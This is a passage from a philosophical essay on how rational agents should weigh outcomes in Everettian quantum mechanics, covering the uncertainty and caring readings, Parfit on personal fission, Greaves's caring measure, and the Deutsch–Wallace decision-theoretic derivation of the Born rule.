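If divergence is correct, these problems disappear and all the old goals carry over. Wilson (2013), in *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, adds that "actual" works like "here" and refers to the speaker's own world. For Alice, "the actual outcome" is whatever happens in her world, and the probability of up is the probability that her world is one of the up worlds. Other worlds count as ways that things might have gone. Even a goal about everybody, such as "that no patient dies of this disease", keeps its old meaning, because it covers only the patients in the agent's own world.

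Divergence does have drawbacks. A diverging universe contains many more things, since every event before a split happens once for each world. *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (Tappenden 2019) also raises a problem about minds. Divergence requires that two Alices in exactly the same mental state be two thinkers, each in her own world. Tappenden suggests that they might be one thinker with several bodies, as one sentence can have several inscriptions. This single Alice would not be in just one of the worlds, so she could not be ignorant of which one she was in. Tappenden admits that the idea is bizarre, but nothing in the physics rules it out, and divergence provides uncertainty only if the idea is false.

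### Can a choice of description make the agent unsure?

Saunders (2016), in *Chance in the Everett interpretation*, a reprint of a 2010 chapter, recommends that if the physics does not decide between overlap and divergence, we choose the picture that makes the theory easier to understand. He chooses divergence because, unlike overlap, it makes sense of uncertainty. Wilson argues similarly. In Saunders's view, branches and their weights are chances because they do everything that chances were supposed to do. He compares this with heat, which physicists explained as the motion of particles, and with color.

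The comparison works better for weights than for uncertainty. A surveyor can describe the roads out of Southville as one road that forks or as two roads that share a stretch, and can pick whichever makes the map clearer. If she picks the second and stands on the shared stretch, she can't say which of the two roads she is on, but she isn't missing any information about the roads under either description. Saunders would answer that diverging worlds, unlike these roads, really are separate. That answer requires a fact about whether they are separate, and he began his argument for choosing divergence by allowing that the mathematics contains no such fact.

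Lu thinks that looking for one adds structure that the many-worlds account was meant to do without. According to Tappenden, Wallace has never seen much difference between the two pictures. In August 2026, Wallace wrote that there may be no fact about whether the world splits or consists of unbranching worlds that extend from the beginning of time to its end. The two pictures might describe the same reality.

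If he is right, the question "which whole world is mine?" has an answer in one description and rests on a mistake in the other, and neither description is better supported. Greaves cannot tell an agent that uses the language of unbranching worlds that it has its facts wrong, but the agent cannot claim to have discovered that it has one future. Its goal "that I am rich" carries over because it adopted a language that the new model did not require.

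The agent's decision may depend on whether it is described as having one unknown future or two successors. Judging Bet by its best result alone is wishful thinking if the agent has one unknown future, but only favouritism if it has two real successors. An agent with two successors could also refuse Bet because it dislikes the gap between one receiving 6 and the other 0. If the agent has one future, there is no such gap, only a risk that the utilities already take into account. The choice between two descriptions of the same facts should not determine which contract it is rational to sign. If it seems to, the description also includes a judgment about how to treat successors.

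Wallace himself stopped relying on the uncertainty reading. By about 2010, as Wilson recounts, he had concluded that probability requires neither uncertainty nor alternative possibilities, however obvious the connection seems. "Intuition, absent supporting arguments, is no guide to truth", Wallace wrote. Wilson replies that intuitions usually fail when we extend them to unfamiliar things, but if Everett was right, branch weights are what people have been calling chances all along. Nobody can be rationally certain that it will rain a year from today while believing there is some chance that it will stay dry. Wilson takes this to be a fact about ordinary weather that new physics gives us no reason to give up.

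In *The Everett Interpretation* (2021), Saunders explains the connection between probability and ignorance in a way that helps Wallace's side more than Wilson's. When we can't predict whether a disaster will happen, we can still commit ourselves to one eventuality, but we will be caught out if another occurs. It is better to prepare for several, for example by taking out insurance. A person about to branch also does better to prepare for several events, because although the events are foreseen, they all happen at the same time. Saunders suggests that we came to think probability must involve ignorance because predictive behaviour is impossible in both cases. If so, an agent could have every practical reason to act as though it were unsure without being ignorant of anything.

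### After the split, before looking

A less disputed kind of ignorance arises just after the measurement. Lev Vaidman imagined that Alice wears a blindfold while it takes place. Afterwards she has two successors, neither of whom has seen the display. Each knows that there is one Alice in the up branch and one in the down branch, but not which one she is. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, because it concerns one's own place in the world and would remain even if one knew everything else. Greaves readily accepts it because the split has already happened and each successor is definitely in one branch, so there is a fact for the successor to be ignorant of.

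The old goals still make sense at this point. A blindfolded successor who hopes she has won 6 hopes for something definite, and so does a doctor whose patient's results are in a sealed envelope.

Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll argue that each successor's confidence that she is in the up branch should equal that branch's weight, not the one half that counting successors would suggest. They derive this from the principle that Alice's confidence about which copy she is should depend only on the parts of the universe that contain her copies. Tappenden, who describes their argument, expects critics to reply that they assumed a principle that yields the result they wanted. His own theory would justify the principle, but it also implies that two blindfolded Alices in the same mental state would be one thinker and would have no ignorance about their location. He restores that ignorance by having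 a bell ring in one branch and a whistle sound in the other, without telling Alice which sound goes with which result.

David Albert objected that Vaidman's uncertainty is avoidable and "comes too late in the game". Alice can leave the blindfold off. And in the spin bet she must sign one of the contracts before the measurement, when neither successor exists yet, so she decides before anyone is unsure of anything. The timing objection remains, but the objection that the uncertainty is avoidable is weaker. In simple models, as Wilson notes, decoherence separates the branches in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, faster than anyone can read a display. Every observer therefore passes through a moment of Vaidman's ignorance, though usually one too short to notice.

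The Reflection argument is meant to show that the agent should be uncertain before the split because her successors will be uncertain after it. Under Bas van Fraassen's original reflection principle, people should match their present beliefs to the beliefs they expect to have later. Greaves points out that this won't work here, because the successors are unsure which branch they are in, and that question doesn't apply to Alice before the split, when she isn't in either. Wallace therefore proposed a principle about plans instead. If I rationally choose a strategy for a later time and learn nothing relevant in between, I should not change it when the time comes.

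In the spin bet, the argument goes as follows. Suppose that the blindfolded successors can still choose a contract and that each is 2/3 confident of being in the up branch. Each then chooses Bet, as an agent with a single-outcome model would. Neither has learned anything relevant since before the measurement, because Alice already knew there would be two branches and knew their weights. A rational Alice should therefore plan for them to choose Bet. If the rules require her to sign beforehand, she should sign the contract she would have planned for them to choose.

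Tappenden's version uses regret. Alice knows that she could wear a blindfold and that, if she did, she would later regret not having placed the bet. Albert may be right that she can avoid the ignorance, but it is still possible, and that possibility is enough to guide her beforehand. Tappenden adds that we treat dice the same way, since a person makes the same bet before the roll with open eyes as after it with closed eyes.

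With dice, however, the same person stands to win or lose before and after the roll. In the spin bet, each of the two blindfolded Alices wants to be rich and has one bank balance in mind. The Alice who signs the contract has the same information as these successors, but for her the words "that I am rich" refer to two balances. Wallace's principle forbids a change of plan without new information, but it is less clear that it forbids a difference in plan between agents whose goals are about different things.

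Greaves grants that the Reflection argument achieves its purpose, but she thinks it obscures the real reason decision theory applies, which is that Alice cares about all of her successors. The argument does seem to need some concern of this kind. What the blindfolded Alices would choose matters to the earlier Alice only if she wants each of them to do well, and it determines her choice only if she would trade one's losses for the other's gains at the rate they would accept themselves. If she cares most about whichever successor ends up worse off, she can know that both would choose Bet while blindfolded and still sign Safe, without overlooking any fact.

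## The caring reading: many futures, all of them mine

If Alice has no uncertainty before the measurement, she needs another reason to take both results into account. On the caring reading, her reason is that both successors are her future, and she cares about her future. The philosopher Derek Parfit arrived at this idea by thinking about brain surgery.

### Parfit's divided man

In *Personal Identity* (1971), Parfit discusses an operation that David Wiggins had imagined. Surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Two people wake up, both with his character and apparent memories of his life. Parfit asks what has happened to the man. If the surgeons had transplanted one half and destroyed the other, most of us would say that he had survived, since people have lived on after losing half their brains. In the double operation, he has the same relation to each of the two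 people as he would have had to that single survivor, so it is hard to see how he could have died. "How could a double success be a failure?" Parfit asks. But he can't have survived as just one of them either, because the two are exactly alike and nothing could make him one rather than the other.

Saunders faced the same three options and concluded that Alice should expect to become exactly one of her successors. Parfit concluded that the man survives as both. The two could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met, so they are different people, and one man cannot be identical with two. Parfit therefore separated survival from identity, arguing that what matters in survival can hold between one person and two, even though identity is one-to-one. He wrote that regarding the operation as death would be like hearing of a drug that doubles your years of life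 and thinking it would kill you. The only difference is that after the operation the extra years run side by side.

Parfit thinks that what matters is mostly psychological. Connectedness consists of direct links between a person at different times, such as those between an experience and the later memory of it, or an intention and the act that carries it out. It comes in degrees. Continuity requires only overlapping chains of these links, so a woman of ninety can be continuous with a child whose experiences she has forgotten. Parfit invented new terms to describe the links without assuming that there is only one person. To "q-remember" an experience is to have an apparent memory that depends in the normal way on an experience somebody had, whether or not that somebody was you. Before the operation, the man can "q-intend" to continue his career as one of the resulting people and to try something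 new as the other.

David Lewis hoped to keep identity as what matters by saying that two people share the body before the split. Parfit replied in 1976 that because the two people share their present stage, that stage is connected to both of their futures. Each person is then connected, in the way that matters, to somebody else's future.

### Greaves's caring measure

In ordinary decision theory, an act is a function from states of the world to consequences, and the agent doesn't know which state is real. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts meet certain conditions, those preferences determine one set of probabilities and, apart from the choice of scale, one utility function. The agent then always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

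Greaves keeps the mathematics and changes what the terms stand for. The states become states of a branch, and an act assigns a consequence to each one. The value of an act is still

V = Σ cᵢuᵢ

where uᵢ is the utility of what successor i receives. The numbers cᵢ still sum to one, but cᵢ is now the degree to which Alice cares about successor i. In the old model she considered several possible successors because she didn't know which of them would be real. In the new one she considers them because they all will be.

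Greaves illustrates this with a form that Alice may sign before a spin measurement. If she signs, her spin-up successor will be force-fed olives, which she hates, and her spin-down successor will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. Greaves supposes that the three outcomes are equally spaced in utility, so let chocolate be worth 1, nothing 0 and olives −1. If Alice cares about her spin-down successor to degree c and her spin-up successor to degree 1 − c, signing is worth c − (1 − c), or 2c − 1.

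| Care for the successor who gets chocolate | Value of signing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | −1/3 | Don't sign |
| 1/2 | 0 | Either |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | Sign |

In the spin bet, where down has weight 1/3, an agent who cares about her successors in proportion to their weights doesn't sign the form. We can also infer how much she cares from her choices. We keep the olives at −1 and replace the chocolate with treats of different value until she is indifferent to signing. If that happens at a treat worth v, then cv = 1 − c, so c = 1/(1 + v). An agent who is indifferent at v = 2 cares about the spin-down successor to degree 1/3. Greaves suggests that we might define the caring measure by the odds at which an agent will bet.

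On Parfit's account, Alice should care about both successors, but the account doesn't settle how much she should care about each. Both remember her whole life, both share her plans, and each is only a moment older than she was. If she cared about them in proportion to psychological connectedness, she would care about them equally and value Bet at 3. Greaves wants her to value it at 4, so she introduces a relation called R*, at first as a placeholder for whatever matters in survival and in caring about the future. The Deutsch–Wallace argument is then meant to prove that R* holds in proportion to branch weight. If it does, continuity and connectedness can't be all that matters. Parfit's argument allows this because it needs only the premise that what matters can hold to two people at once. As Parfit (1993) pointed out, it does not start from the claim that psychological continuity is what matters.

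But R* is harder to recognise in ordinary life than Parfit's relation, because everyone is familiar with remembering and intending, but nobody has ever noticed the weight of a branch. Greaves replies that self-interest is just as hard to justify, since we can also ask why I should care about a later person just because that person remembers my life. She thinks the only answers are that this is what self-interest is, and that people who neglected their futures left few continuers. Likewise, people who neglected their heavier branches have few continuers there. This evolutionary explanation is weaker for weight than for self-interest, because it will satisfy only someone who already thinks that what happens in heavy branches matters more.

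### Is it the old goal?

On one view, Alice's concern for her future was always a concern for whoever continues her, and she has discovered that there are more such people than she thought. The successor who sees up would have exactly the same body, memories and plans if the down branch did not exist, and in that case Alice would have cared about this person without hesitation. It would be odd if she stopped because someone else exists whom neither of them will ever meet. Parfit appeals here to Bernard Williams's principle that we should assert an important judgment in one case and deny it in another only on importantly different grounds. *Three kinds of branching universe* (Wallace 2005) describes the caring reading as the view that an agent should act to benefit its descendants for exactly the reason that an agent in an unbranching world benefits its one descendant. Greaves adds that this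 is all there has ever been to caring about our futures, whether or not we realised it.

On the opposite view, the old goal was about one person, and Alice has replaced it. Parfit's own paper gives this view some support. He describes the belief that identity matters as natural and hard to overcome, and he offers his account as a better way of thinking. Alice may be right to accept the correction, but that doesn't show that she had the corrected goal all along.

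Price (2008) goes further in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, arguing that people can have preferences about anything real, including the whole array of branches that the many-worlds model adds. Rationality governs how they pursue those preferences but doesn't determine what the preferences are. Price imagines deciding something that will affect a group of children and then learning that he will be reincarnated as one of them. He might now favour that child, or he might care about the whole group as before. The theory of rational choice doesn't require either, because a decision depends on what he cares about when he makes it, and that need not include his own survival. By the same reasoning, the discovery that two people will continue Alice doesn't settle what she should want for them.

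Wei Dai's point that selfishness depends on a "SELF" label suggests why this dispute is hard to resolve. After a split, two successors have an equal claim to the label, and Parfit in effect applies it to both. If the label was just shorthand for continuity, selfishness survives with more beneficiaries. If it was meant to refer to exactly one thing, selfishness no longer has an object, and Alice's care for her successors is more like a parent's care for two children. Her past behaviour fits either account, because as far as she knew she had only ever had one future self to look after, so her old goal may have been indefinite on this point.

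The two sides are more convincing about different parts of the goal. Parfit gives a good reason to think that concern for *each* successor carries over. A parent who has a second child need not find a new kind of love for it, but does have to decide how to share things between the two children, and love for the first could not have settled that in advance. Alice is in a similar position. If one contract gives all her successors 3.8 and another gives them all 3.7, her old utilities are enough to choose the first. To compare Bet with Safe, she also needs a rate of exchange between successors, which her old goal did not include.

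In the old model, the number 2/3 was Alice's confidence that she would see up, and an agent with quite different goals would have used the same number. On the caring reading, it measures how much she cares about the successor who sees up, so it is part of what she wants rather than what she believes. An agent that kept its utility function separate from its picture of the world has to move this number from that picture into the utility function.

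This move also threatens the agent's reasons for believing the new model. Physicists accept quantum mechanics because they have seen results to which it gives high probability. If weights measure only care, it is unclear why seeing high-weight results should count in the theory's favour. In a talk, *Probability in the Everett interpretation* (2006), Greaves considers the worry that knowing how to act if a theory is true seems irrelevant to whether we should believe it. In her earlier paper, she answers with a betting argument. The caring measure fixes the odds Alice accepts before a measurement. If she then revises her belief in the theory by any rule except the standard one, a bookmaker can offer her a series of bets that she will accept but that together lose money in every branch. Greaves admits that the argument doesn't apply to an agent who refuses to revise its belief at all.

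### Promises, books and prizes

Olives and chocolate are good or bad for the successor who gets them. But many goals are not about anyone's welfare, and caring about successors does not always tell an agent how to pursue those goals.

Suppose Alice has promised to repay a friend on Friday. If surgeons divided her brain, there would be one friend and two people who q-remember making the promise, and it would be unclear who owed the money. A quantum split is simpler, because the friend splits too. In each branch, one Alice owes money to one friend, so each successor has the same duty as a single successor would. Alice can't escape the debt by leaving it to one successor and the fun to the other. Parfit notes that a man torn between duty and desire gains nothing by assigning duty to one of the resulting people, who would face the same conflict.

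The promise carries over, then, but Alice can no longer hope to keep it in every branch. She used to run a small risk of failing to pay, and now she knows that an accident will stop her in some branches of small weight. If her rule was never to make a promise she knew would be broken, she can't make any. She could instead keep the total weight of the branches with broken promises as low as possible. But then she is treating kept promises as a quantity to maximize, and many people who take promises seriously don't think of them that way.

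An ambition to finish a book is less definite. If brain surgery split Alice into two people, one could write the last chapters while the other went travelling, and the traveller could later buy a copy. After a quantum split, the traveller lives in a world without the book. Whether the other successor's finished book satisfies Alice's ambition depends on what she wanted. If she wanted the book to exist, one branch is enough, and she will achieve her goal even if she stays in bed, because in some very low-weight branch she gets up and writes it. If she wanted the people around her to read it, she should want it finished in branches with as much total weight as possible. In a single-outcome model, these two ambitions led to the same behaviour, so she never had to choose between them.

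A goal may also concern something that no successor will see. Papineau (2003), in *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, defends someone who cares whether a secret garden flourishes after his death, though no conscious being will ever enjoy it. Like the doctor who will die before her patient's treatment, he will have no successors to care about when the result comes in. Greaves allows R* to hold between stages of whole branches as well as between stages of people, and Price thinks that a caring measure, if it works at all, should apply to anything of value in a branch. Extended in this way, the reading covers the doctor and the gardener. Parfit's argument then has to change too, because it was about what matters in one's own survival. One could perhaps say that the garden in each branch continues the present garden just as each later Alice continues Alice.

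The goal of being the only winner survives branching least well. In *The MWI and Distributive Justice*, Papineau and Rowe (2023) imagine two people in pain, Ann and Bill, and a single dose of a drug that only one of them can have. If a quantum lottery decides between them with weights of 60 and 40 per cent, Ann gets the dose in one branch and Bill gets it in the other. Papineau and Rowe conclude that the dose is divisible after all. If the prize is a trophy instead, each branch still has just one winner, and if Ann wanted the admiration of the people around her, she has lost nothing. But if she wanted to do something that nobody else would ever do, no contest whose result depends on chance can give her that, because Bill wins in another branch. Caring more about one successor or less about another won't help, because she wanted there to be no other winner.

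### Is ordinary probability any better off?

On the caring reading, Alice still needs a reason to weight her successors by 2/3 and 1/3. Papineau (1996), in *Many Minds are No Worse than One*, argues that this weighting needs no more justification than our ordinary use of probability. Everyone agrees that a rational agent should prefer actions that make good results objectively probable. But people want the results themselves, and a probable result may not happen. Papineau finds no good reason to choose by probability in that case. We can't say that doing so will get us what we want, because it may not. Many philosophers, he reports, now accept the rule without any justification. Believers in many worlds can do the same and stipulate that agents should weight results by the squared amplitudes.

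Papineau and Rowe illustrate the puzzle with a horse-racing bet that had a 90 per cent chance of winning £100. The horse loses, and the bettor has gained nothing from having had a good chance. Papineau (2007), in *Probabilities and Choices in Many Worlds*, suggests that chance and choice may make better sense if every result occurs. The idea is attractive because in the old model Alice may choose Bet for the best of reasons and end up with 0, while in the new one she is certain to get what she aims at, a spread of results with a weighted value of 4.

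Price denies that the two cases are equal. He compares probabilities to a map marked with places to find food and water. We need no further argument for using the map to find water, because that is its purpose, and the purpose of probabilities is to help us make decisions when we don't know enough. We also have a good reason to discount unlikely results. Price imagines that a shark has bitten off his right leg and that a clinic offers to grow him a new one, at a small risk that he will lose the left leg too. He accepts, and gives little thought to the version of himself with no legs, because that man will probably never exist. Then he learns that the surgeons copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who wakes up legless in another ward. He is now much less happy to accept. Hearing that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight doesn't reassure him, because the legless man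 is still real. Greaves needs low branch weight to be as good a reason for neglecting someone as the belief that he doesn't exist, even though Alice is certain that he does.

This is a serious objection, but it doesn't fully resolve Papineau's puzzle. Price explains why Alice may give less thought to a person she believes is unlikely to exist, but not why a weight of 1/3 in the electron should make her exactly one-third confident of seeing down. A believer in collapse has to make that inference too, and Papineau is right that nobody has an agreed justification for it. In both models, then, Alice relies on a number from physics without a proof that she should. In the old model she uses it to judge who is likely to exist, and in the new one to decide how much a person who certainly will exist may lose for the sake of another. Papineau's argument permits her to use the weights this way, but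 it doesn't show that she was already committed to doing so when all she wanted was to be rich.

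## The Deutsch–Wallace argument that successors must be weighted by the Born rule

Papineau argues that Alice may weight her successors by the Born rule. Deutsch and Wallace try to prove that anyone who knows the quantum state and has consistent preferences must do so. If the proof works, the physics and some conditions on rational choice determine the rate of exchange missing from Alice's old goal. She can then translate "that I am rich" without deciding anything new.

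Deutsch published the first version of the argument in 1999, and Greaves reconstructs it clearly. Wallace's *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood* (2005) simplifies the opening step by erasing the record of the result.

### Equal weights

Begin with an easier bet, on an electron for which up and down each have weight 1/2. One contract, Pay-on-up, gives 6 to the successor who sees up and 0 to the other. Pay-on-down swaps the payoffs. Let |6⟩ and |0⟩ stand for the states of a successor who has received 6 or 0. The two contracts lead to these states:

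Pay-on-up: √(1/2) |up⟩ |6⟩ + √(1/2) |down⟩ |0⟩

Pay-on-down: √(1/2) |down⟩ |6⟩ + √(1/2) |up⟩ |0⟩

The states differ, because the rich successor has a display reading "up" in one and "down" in the other. But Alice wants money and doesn't care about spins. Once the contract has paid out, she won't mind if somebody resets the electron and the display and wipes every other trace of the result, including her memory of it. Both contracts then lead to the same state:

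√(1/2) |blank⟩ |6⟩ + √(1/2) |blank⟩ |0⟩

Two contracts that produce the same physical state must have the same value. Since Alice is also indifferent to the erasure, Pay-on-up and Pay-on-down must be equally good without it. Let c be how much she cares about the successor who sees up, and 1 − c how much she cares about the other. Pay-on-up is worth 6c and Pay-on-down is worth 6(1 − c), and these are equal only if c is 1/2.

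Real erasure always leaves some microscopic difference in the surroundings. Wallace answers that there are vastly many "blank" states, which Alice cannot tell apart and has no reason to rank. Either contract, followed by erasure, leads to one of these same states, which is enough for the argument.

With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the swap no longer gives a match. After erasure, Pay-on-up leaves the 6 in a branch of weight 2/3 and Pay-on-down leaves it in a branch of weight 1/3. Further erasure can't fix this, because nothing the successors do inside their branches can change the weights. Wallace takes this to explain why weight matters. Erasure can remove a physical difference that Alice doesn't care about, and one that she does care about belongs in her utilities, but erasure can't remove a difference in weight.

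### From three equal branches to two unequal ones

For the real spin bet, Deutsch's method is to turn two unequal branches into several equal ones. Take an auxiliary system with three states, |1⟩, |2⟩ and |3⟩, and let it interact with the electron so that "up" goes with an equal superposition of 1 and 2, and "down" goes with 3. The joint state is

√(2/3) |up⟩ (√(1/2) |1⟩ + √(1/2) |2⟩) + √(1/3) |down⟩ |3⟩

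and since √(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3), this is the same as

√(1/3) |up⟩ |1⟩ + √(1/3) |up⟩ |2⟩ + √(1/3) |down⟩ |3⟩

Alice can now learn the spin by reading the auxiliary system. A reading of 1 or 2 means up, and 3 means down. Each reading has weight 1/3, so the swapping argument applies to any pair of them, and she must care about the three successors equally. Bet pays 6 on two of the readings and 0 on the other, so it is worth (6 + 6 + 0)/3 = 4.

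Bet is worth 4 if she measures the electron in this indirect way. To extend this value to the direct measurement, Deutsch needs measurement neutrality, the principle that an agent should be indifferent to how a measurement is physically carried out, given the same state, measured quantity and payoffs. Reading the auxiliary system is one way of measuring this electron's spin, so Bet must be worth 4 whichever way she measures it. The direct measurement leaves her only two successors, and a value of 4 means that 2/3 of her concern goes to the one who sees spin up.

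The same construction works for any fractions. If the results have weights m/n and (n − m)/n and pay u₁ and u₂, then

V = (m u₁ + (n − m) u₂)/n

An irrational weight, such as 1/√2, lies between rational weights as close to it as we like, and this fixes its value too. For any number of results, the formula becomes V = Σ wᵢuᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of branch i. This is the expected utility that Alice used in the old model. Safe is worth 3.8, which is less than Bet, so she must sign Bet.

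### Where the branch counter gets off

A branch counter, who thinks that every branch matters equally, can accept nearly all of this. When the weights are equal, there is one branch for each result, and the branch counter agrees that each deserves an equal share. In the roundabout measurement, two of the three successors receive 6, so the branch counter also values Bet at 4. The branch counter disagrees only at the last step. A direct measurement produces one successor with 6 and one with 0, so the branch counter then values Bet at 3, less than Safe.

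A branch counter therefore has to know how the apparatus works before accepting a bet, because on this view the two devices produce different populations of successors, and that difference is relevant to the choice. Greaves points out that insisting on measurement neutrality here begs the question against branch counting.

She and Wallace have a better reply, which is that the branch counter relies on a number that doesn't exist. Branches always interfere with one another very slightly, so we have to decide how much interference to tolerate. In Wallace's example, somebody lowers the maximum overlap from one part in 10 to the power 10¹⁰ to nine-tenths of that. No experiment could detect the difference, but the number of successors may change dramatically. An equally tiny rotation of the set of states we use to pick out the branches can do the same.

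Successors are even harder to count in realistic models. These have infinitely many dimensions, and quantities such as position vary continuously, so there may be no separate successors to count. Wallace concludes that there isn't even an approximate number of branches. The number of clouds in the sky is vague too, but we can usually at least say whether there are more than yesterday. None of this noticeably affects the total weight of the "up" branches.

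This reply rules out branch counting, but it doesn't establish measurement neutrality. Alice might give up counting and still have no reason to treat the two devices alike.

### Can we take measurement neutrality for granted?

The principle seems innocent partly because it resembles another principle that is innocent. Suppose Alice's source emits electrons whose spin is definitely up, and she places a magnet between the source and the detector to turn the spin. If we count the magnet as part of the source, she measures a superposed electron vertically. If we count it as part of the detector, she measures an "up" electron along a different axis. The equipment is the same either way, so the bet must have the same value under both descriptions. Greaves calls this principle Physicality and regards it as obviously correct.

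There, one process has two descriptions, whereas Deutsch's last step involves two processes that share a description, and it is less clear that these must be equally good. Physicists do treat the state and the measured quantity as all that matters, but Wallace concedes that they usually do so because these determine the probabilities, by the Born rule. An Everettian who is trying to derive the rule can't use that reason.

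The uncertainty reading offers another defence of measurement neutrality. If Alice is unsure which result she will see, a measuring device is a means of finding out, and she need not care how it works so long as it does. If the device splits the "up" result into 1 and 2, she is also unsure which of those she will see, but that doesn't affect her payoff. On the caring reading, Alice has nothing to find out because she already knows the state, and the apparatus is a machine for producing successors. Greaves, who rejects the uncertainty reading, therefore thinks that measurement neutrality is true but that no one can use it as a starting point. Wallace agrees that it has no available defence without the uncertainty reading.

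Greaves's fallback is to accept the Born rule as more or less primitive, a basic part of rational care for the future in a branching world. She also thinks the alternatives are much worse than they look. One alternative is to square the weights and rescale them to sum to one. For the spin bet this gives 4/5 and 1/5, and Bet is worth 4.8. But if we describe the up branch as two branches of weight 1/3, which we are free to do, the same rule gives the "up" successors a total share of 2/3, and Bet is worth 4. A rule that depends on an arbitrary description can't guide action. Greaves grants that a case-by-case list of preferences with no principle behind it could be consistent, but ordinary decision theory already excludes such lists when outcomes are uncertain, and she sees no reason to be more tolerant here.

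On this fallback, the proof shows that the Born rule fits with the other principles of choice, but it would not persuade anyone who rejected the rule. The weighting is then an addition to Alice's old goal, though a well-supported one.

### Wallace's axioms

Wallace replaced measurement neutrality with assumptions that he thought an agent could defend without being uncertain of anything. The fullest list discussed here is the ten axioms in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009). An act is anything the agent can do that changes the quantum state of its branch, such as signing a contract and running the measurement. The first four axioms concern which acts are available, and the other six restrict the agent's preferences among them.

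| Axiom | In plain words | Its job in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Reward availability | The agent can always arrange for all its successors to get a given reward | Supplies sure things, like Safe, to compare with gambles |
| Branching availability | The agent can always bring about a split with any weights it likes | Supplies the three branches of weight 1/3 |
| Erasure | Two successors with the same reward can always reach the same state, forgetting how they got there | Removes the record of up or down |
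| Problem continuity | An act very close to an available act is also available | Ensures that there are nearby acts to compare |
| Ordering | The agent can rank its acts, and the ranking has no loops | Lets a chain of indifferences link one contract to another |
| Diachronic consistency | If every successor would prefer one way of carrying on, so does the agent now | Passes the successors' indifference to erasure back to Alice |
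| Microstate indifference | The agent doesn't care about microscopic detail within a single macroscopic state | Makes the leftover traces of erasure harmless |
| Branching indifference | The agent doesn't care about a split that leaves every successor's reward unchanged | Links one large branch to several small ones |
| State supervenience | Preferences depend only on the physical states that acts lead to | Turns "same final state" into "same value" |
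| Solution continuity | A very small change in two acts doesn't reverse a clear preference between them | Excludes rules such as "only the worst branch matters" |

These axioms allow the direct and roundabout measurements to be compared without assuming measurement neutrality. Suppose that, after the direct measurement, the successor who has won 6 triggers another split into two branches of equal weight, both of which keep the money. By branching indifference, this successor is indifferent to the split, and by diachronic consistency, so is Alice. There are now three branches of weight 1/3, two of them with 6. After erasure, the state is the same as the roundabout measurement would have left, so by state supervenience the two measurements have the same value.

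From here Wallace proves that an agent must be indifferent between two acts if each reward has the same weight under both. If there are only two possible rewards, the agent must also prefer the act that gives more weight to the better one. Finally, he proves that for some utility function, the agent always prefers the act with the higher average utility, weighted by branch weight.

A branch counter will reject branching indifference, and Wallace's main defence of it is again that there is no such thing as the number of branches, so nobody can act on it. Other rivals break other axioms. David Albert suggested, roughly, that Alice might care more about fatter successors, since there is more of her in their branches, and Papineau commented specifically on this "fatness argument" in *Transcript discussion Albert* (2007). Unlike the number of branches, fatness can be measured. But suppose that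 a large meal is on offer after the spin bet and that neither successor cares about eating it or getting fatter. Under Albert's rule, the earlier Alice would pay to have the winner fed, because a fatter winner makes Bet more valuable to her. She would be paying for something that none of her successors wants, which diachronic consistency forbids. Whether she must obey that axiom depends on how far an agent's interests can differ from those of its successors.

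In *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Mandolesi (2015) reorganized the derivation and suggested repairs for some of its formal problems. In a sequel of the same title, Mandolesi (2018) examined the concepts and axioms, and denied that the theorem makes it rational for Everettians to decide by the Born rule. Since a repaired proof derives the conclusion from the axioms, the dispute is mostly about whether an agent has to accept them.

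### What the theorem fixes

The theorem determines how much Alice must care about each successor, but not what is good for them. Her utility function is no more constrained than it was in the old model, and is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. If she hated gambling so much that a quiet life with the Safe contract was worth 4.2 to her, she could sign Safe and satisfy every axiom.

The Deutsch–Wallace argument leaves much less room for disagreement than ordinary decision theory. Savage's theorem allows two rational people with the same evidence to differ about the chance of rain tomorrow, but under the Deutsch–Wallace argument, two rational Everettians who know the quantum state must give their successors the same weights.

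This proof of the Born rule would not work in the old model, where Alice has a single future. Wallace argues that where only one result occurs, it would be absurd to require indifference between bets just because their weights are equal. If the result will be up, Pay-on-up is the better contract, and anyone who knew this would choose it whatever the weights were. Even if nobody can know it, the weights leave out a relevant fact. In a branching world there is no such fact to leave out, because both results occur and a complete description of the state includes them both.

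This advantage is hard to reconcile with some versions of the uncertainty reading. If Alice belongs to one whole unbranching world, as Wilson proposes, then there is a fact about whether her world is an up world, and she would want to know it before choosing between Pay-on-up and Pay-on-down. The uncertainty reading makes measurement neutrality easier to accept, but in this form it also restores the kind of missing fact that makes the proof fail in the old model. The caring reading has no missing fact, but it requires the agent to defend branching indifference.

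### Betting advice and observed frequencies

Albert (2010), in *Probability in the Everett picture*, objects that the whole project answers the wrong question. If physicists measure a thousand electrons like the one in the spin bet, they find that about 667 are up and want a theory that explains why. The Deutsch–Wallace theorem is about how an agent should bet if it already believes the many-worlds model, and even good betting advice doesn't explain why the number was near 667 rather than 500.

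Every sequence of a thousand results occurs in some branch, including one with a thousand ups. If we count each sequence as one branch, more than 99 per cent have between 450 and 550 ups, which is not what physicists find. Neill Graham proposed a rule of this kind in 1973, and Saunders notes in *Finite frequentism explains quantum probability* that it contradicts the Born rule. If we weight the sequences instead, those with between 620 and 713 ups have more than 99 per cent of the total weight, which matches what physicists find. But this explains the observations only if we are justified in expecting to find ourselves in the branches with most of the weight. Wallace himself warns that we can't use the low weight of odd sequences as a reason to ignore them while we are still trying to show that weight is related to probability.

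His side can answer that the theorem supplies the missing connection. On this view, something is a probability if it guides rational action in a certain way, and the theorem shows that weight does. Low-weight sequences are then improbable in the only sense the word has. Collapse theories don't guarantee 667 either, and only make numbers far from it improbable.

I find this only half convincing. A believer in collapse can add that only one sequence occurred and that the theory made one like ours likely. An Everettian on the caring reading can't add this, because all the sequences occurred, and the fact that Alice ought to have cared little about some of her successors doesn't explain why we are not among them. Saunders describes observed frequencies as the one small thing that an explanation by rational agency leaves unexplained. They may be small next to the whole of quantum mechanics, but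 they make up most of the evidence for it. Albert's objection doesn't change the spin bet for an agent already committed to the model, but it does challenge her reasons for that commitment.

### The redundancy dilemma

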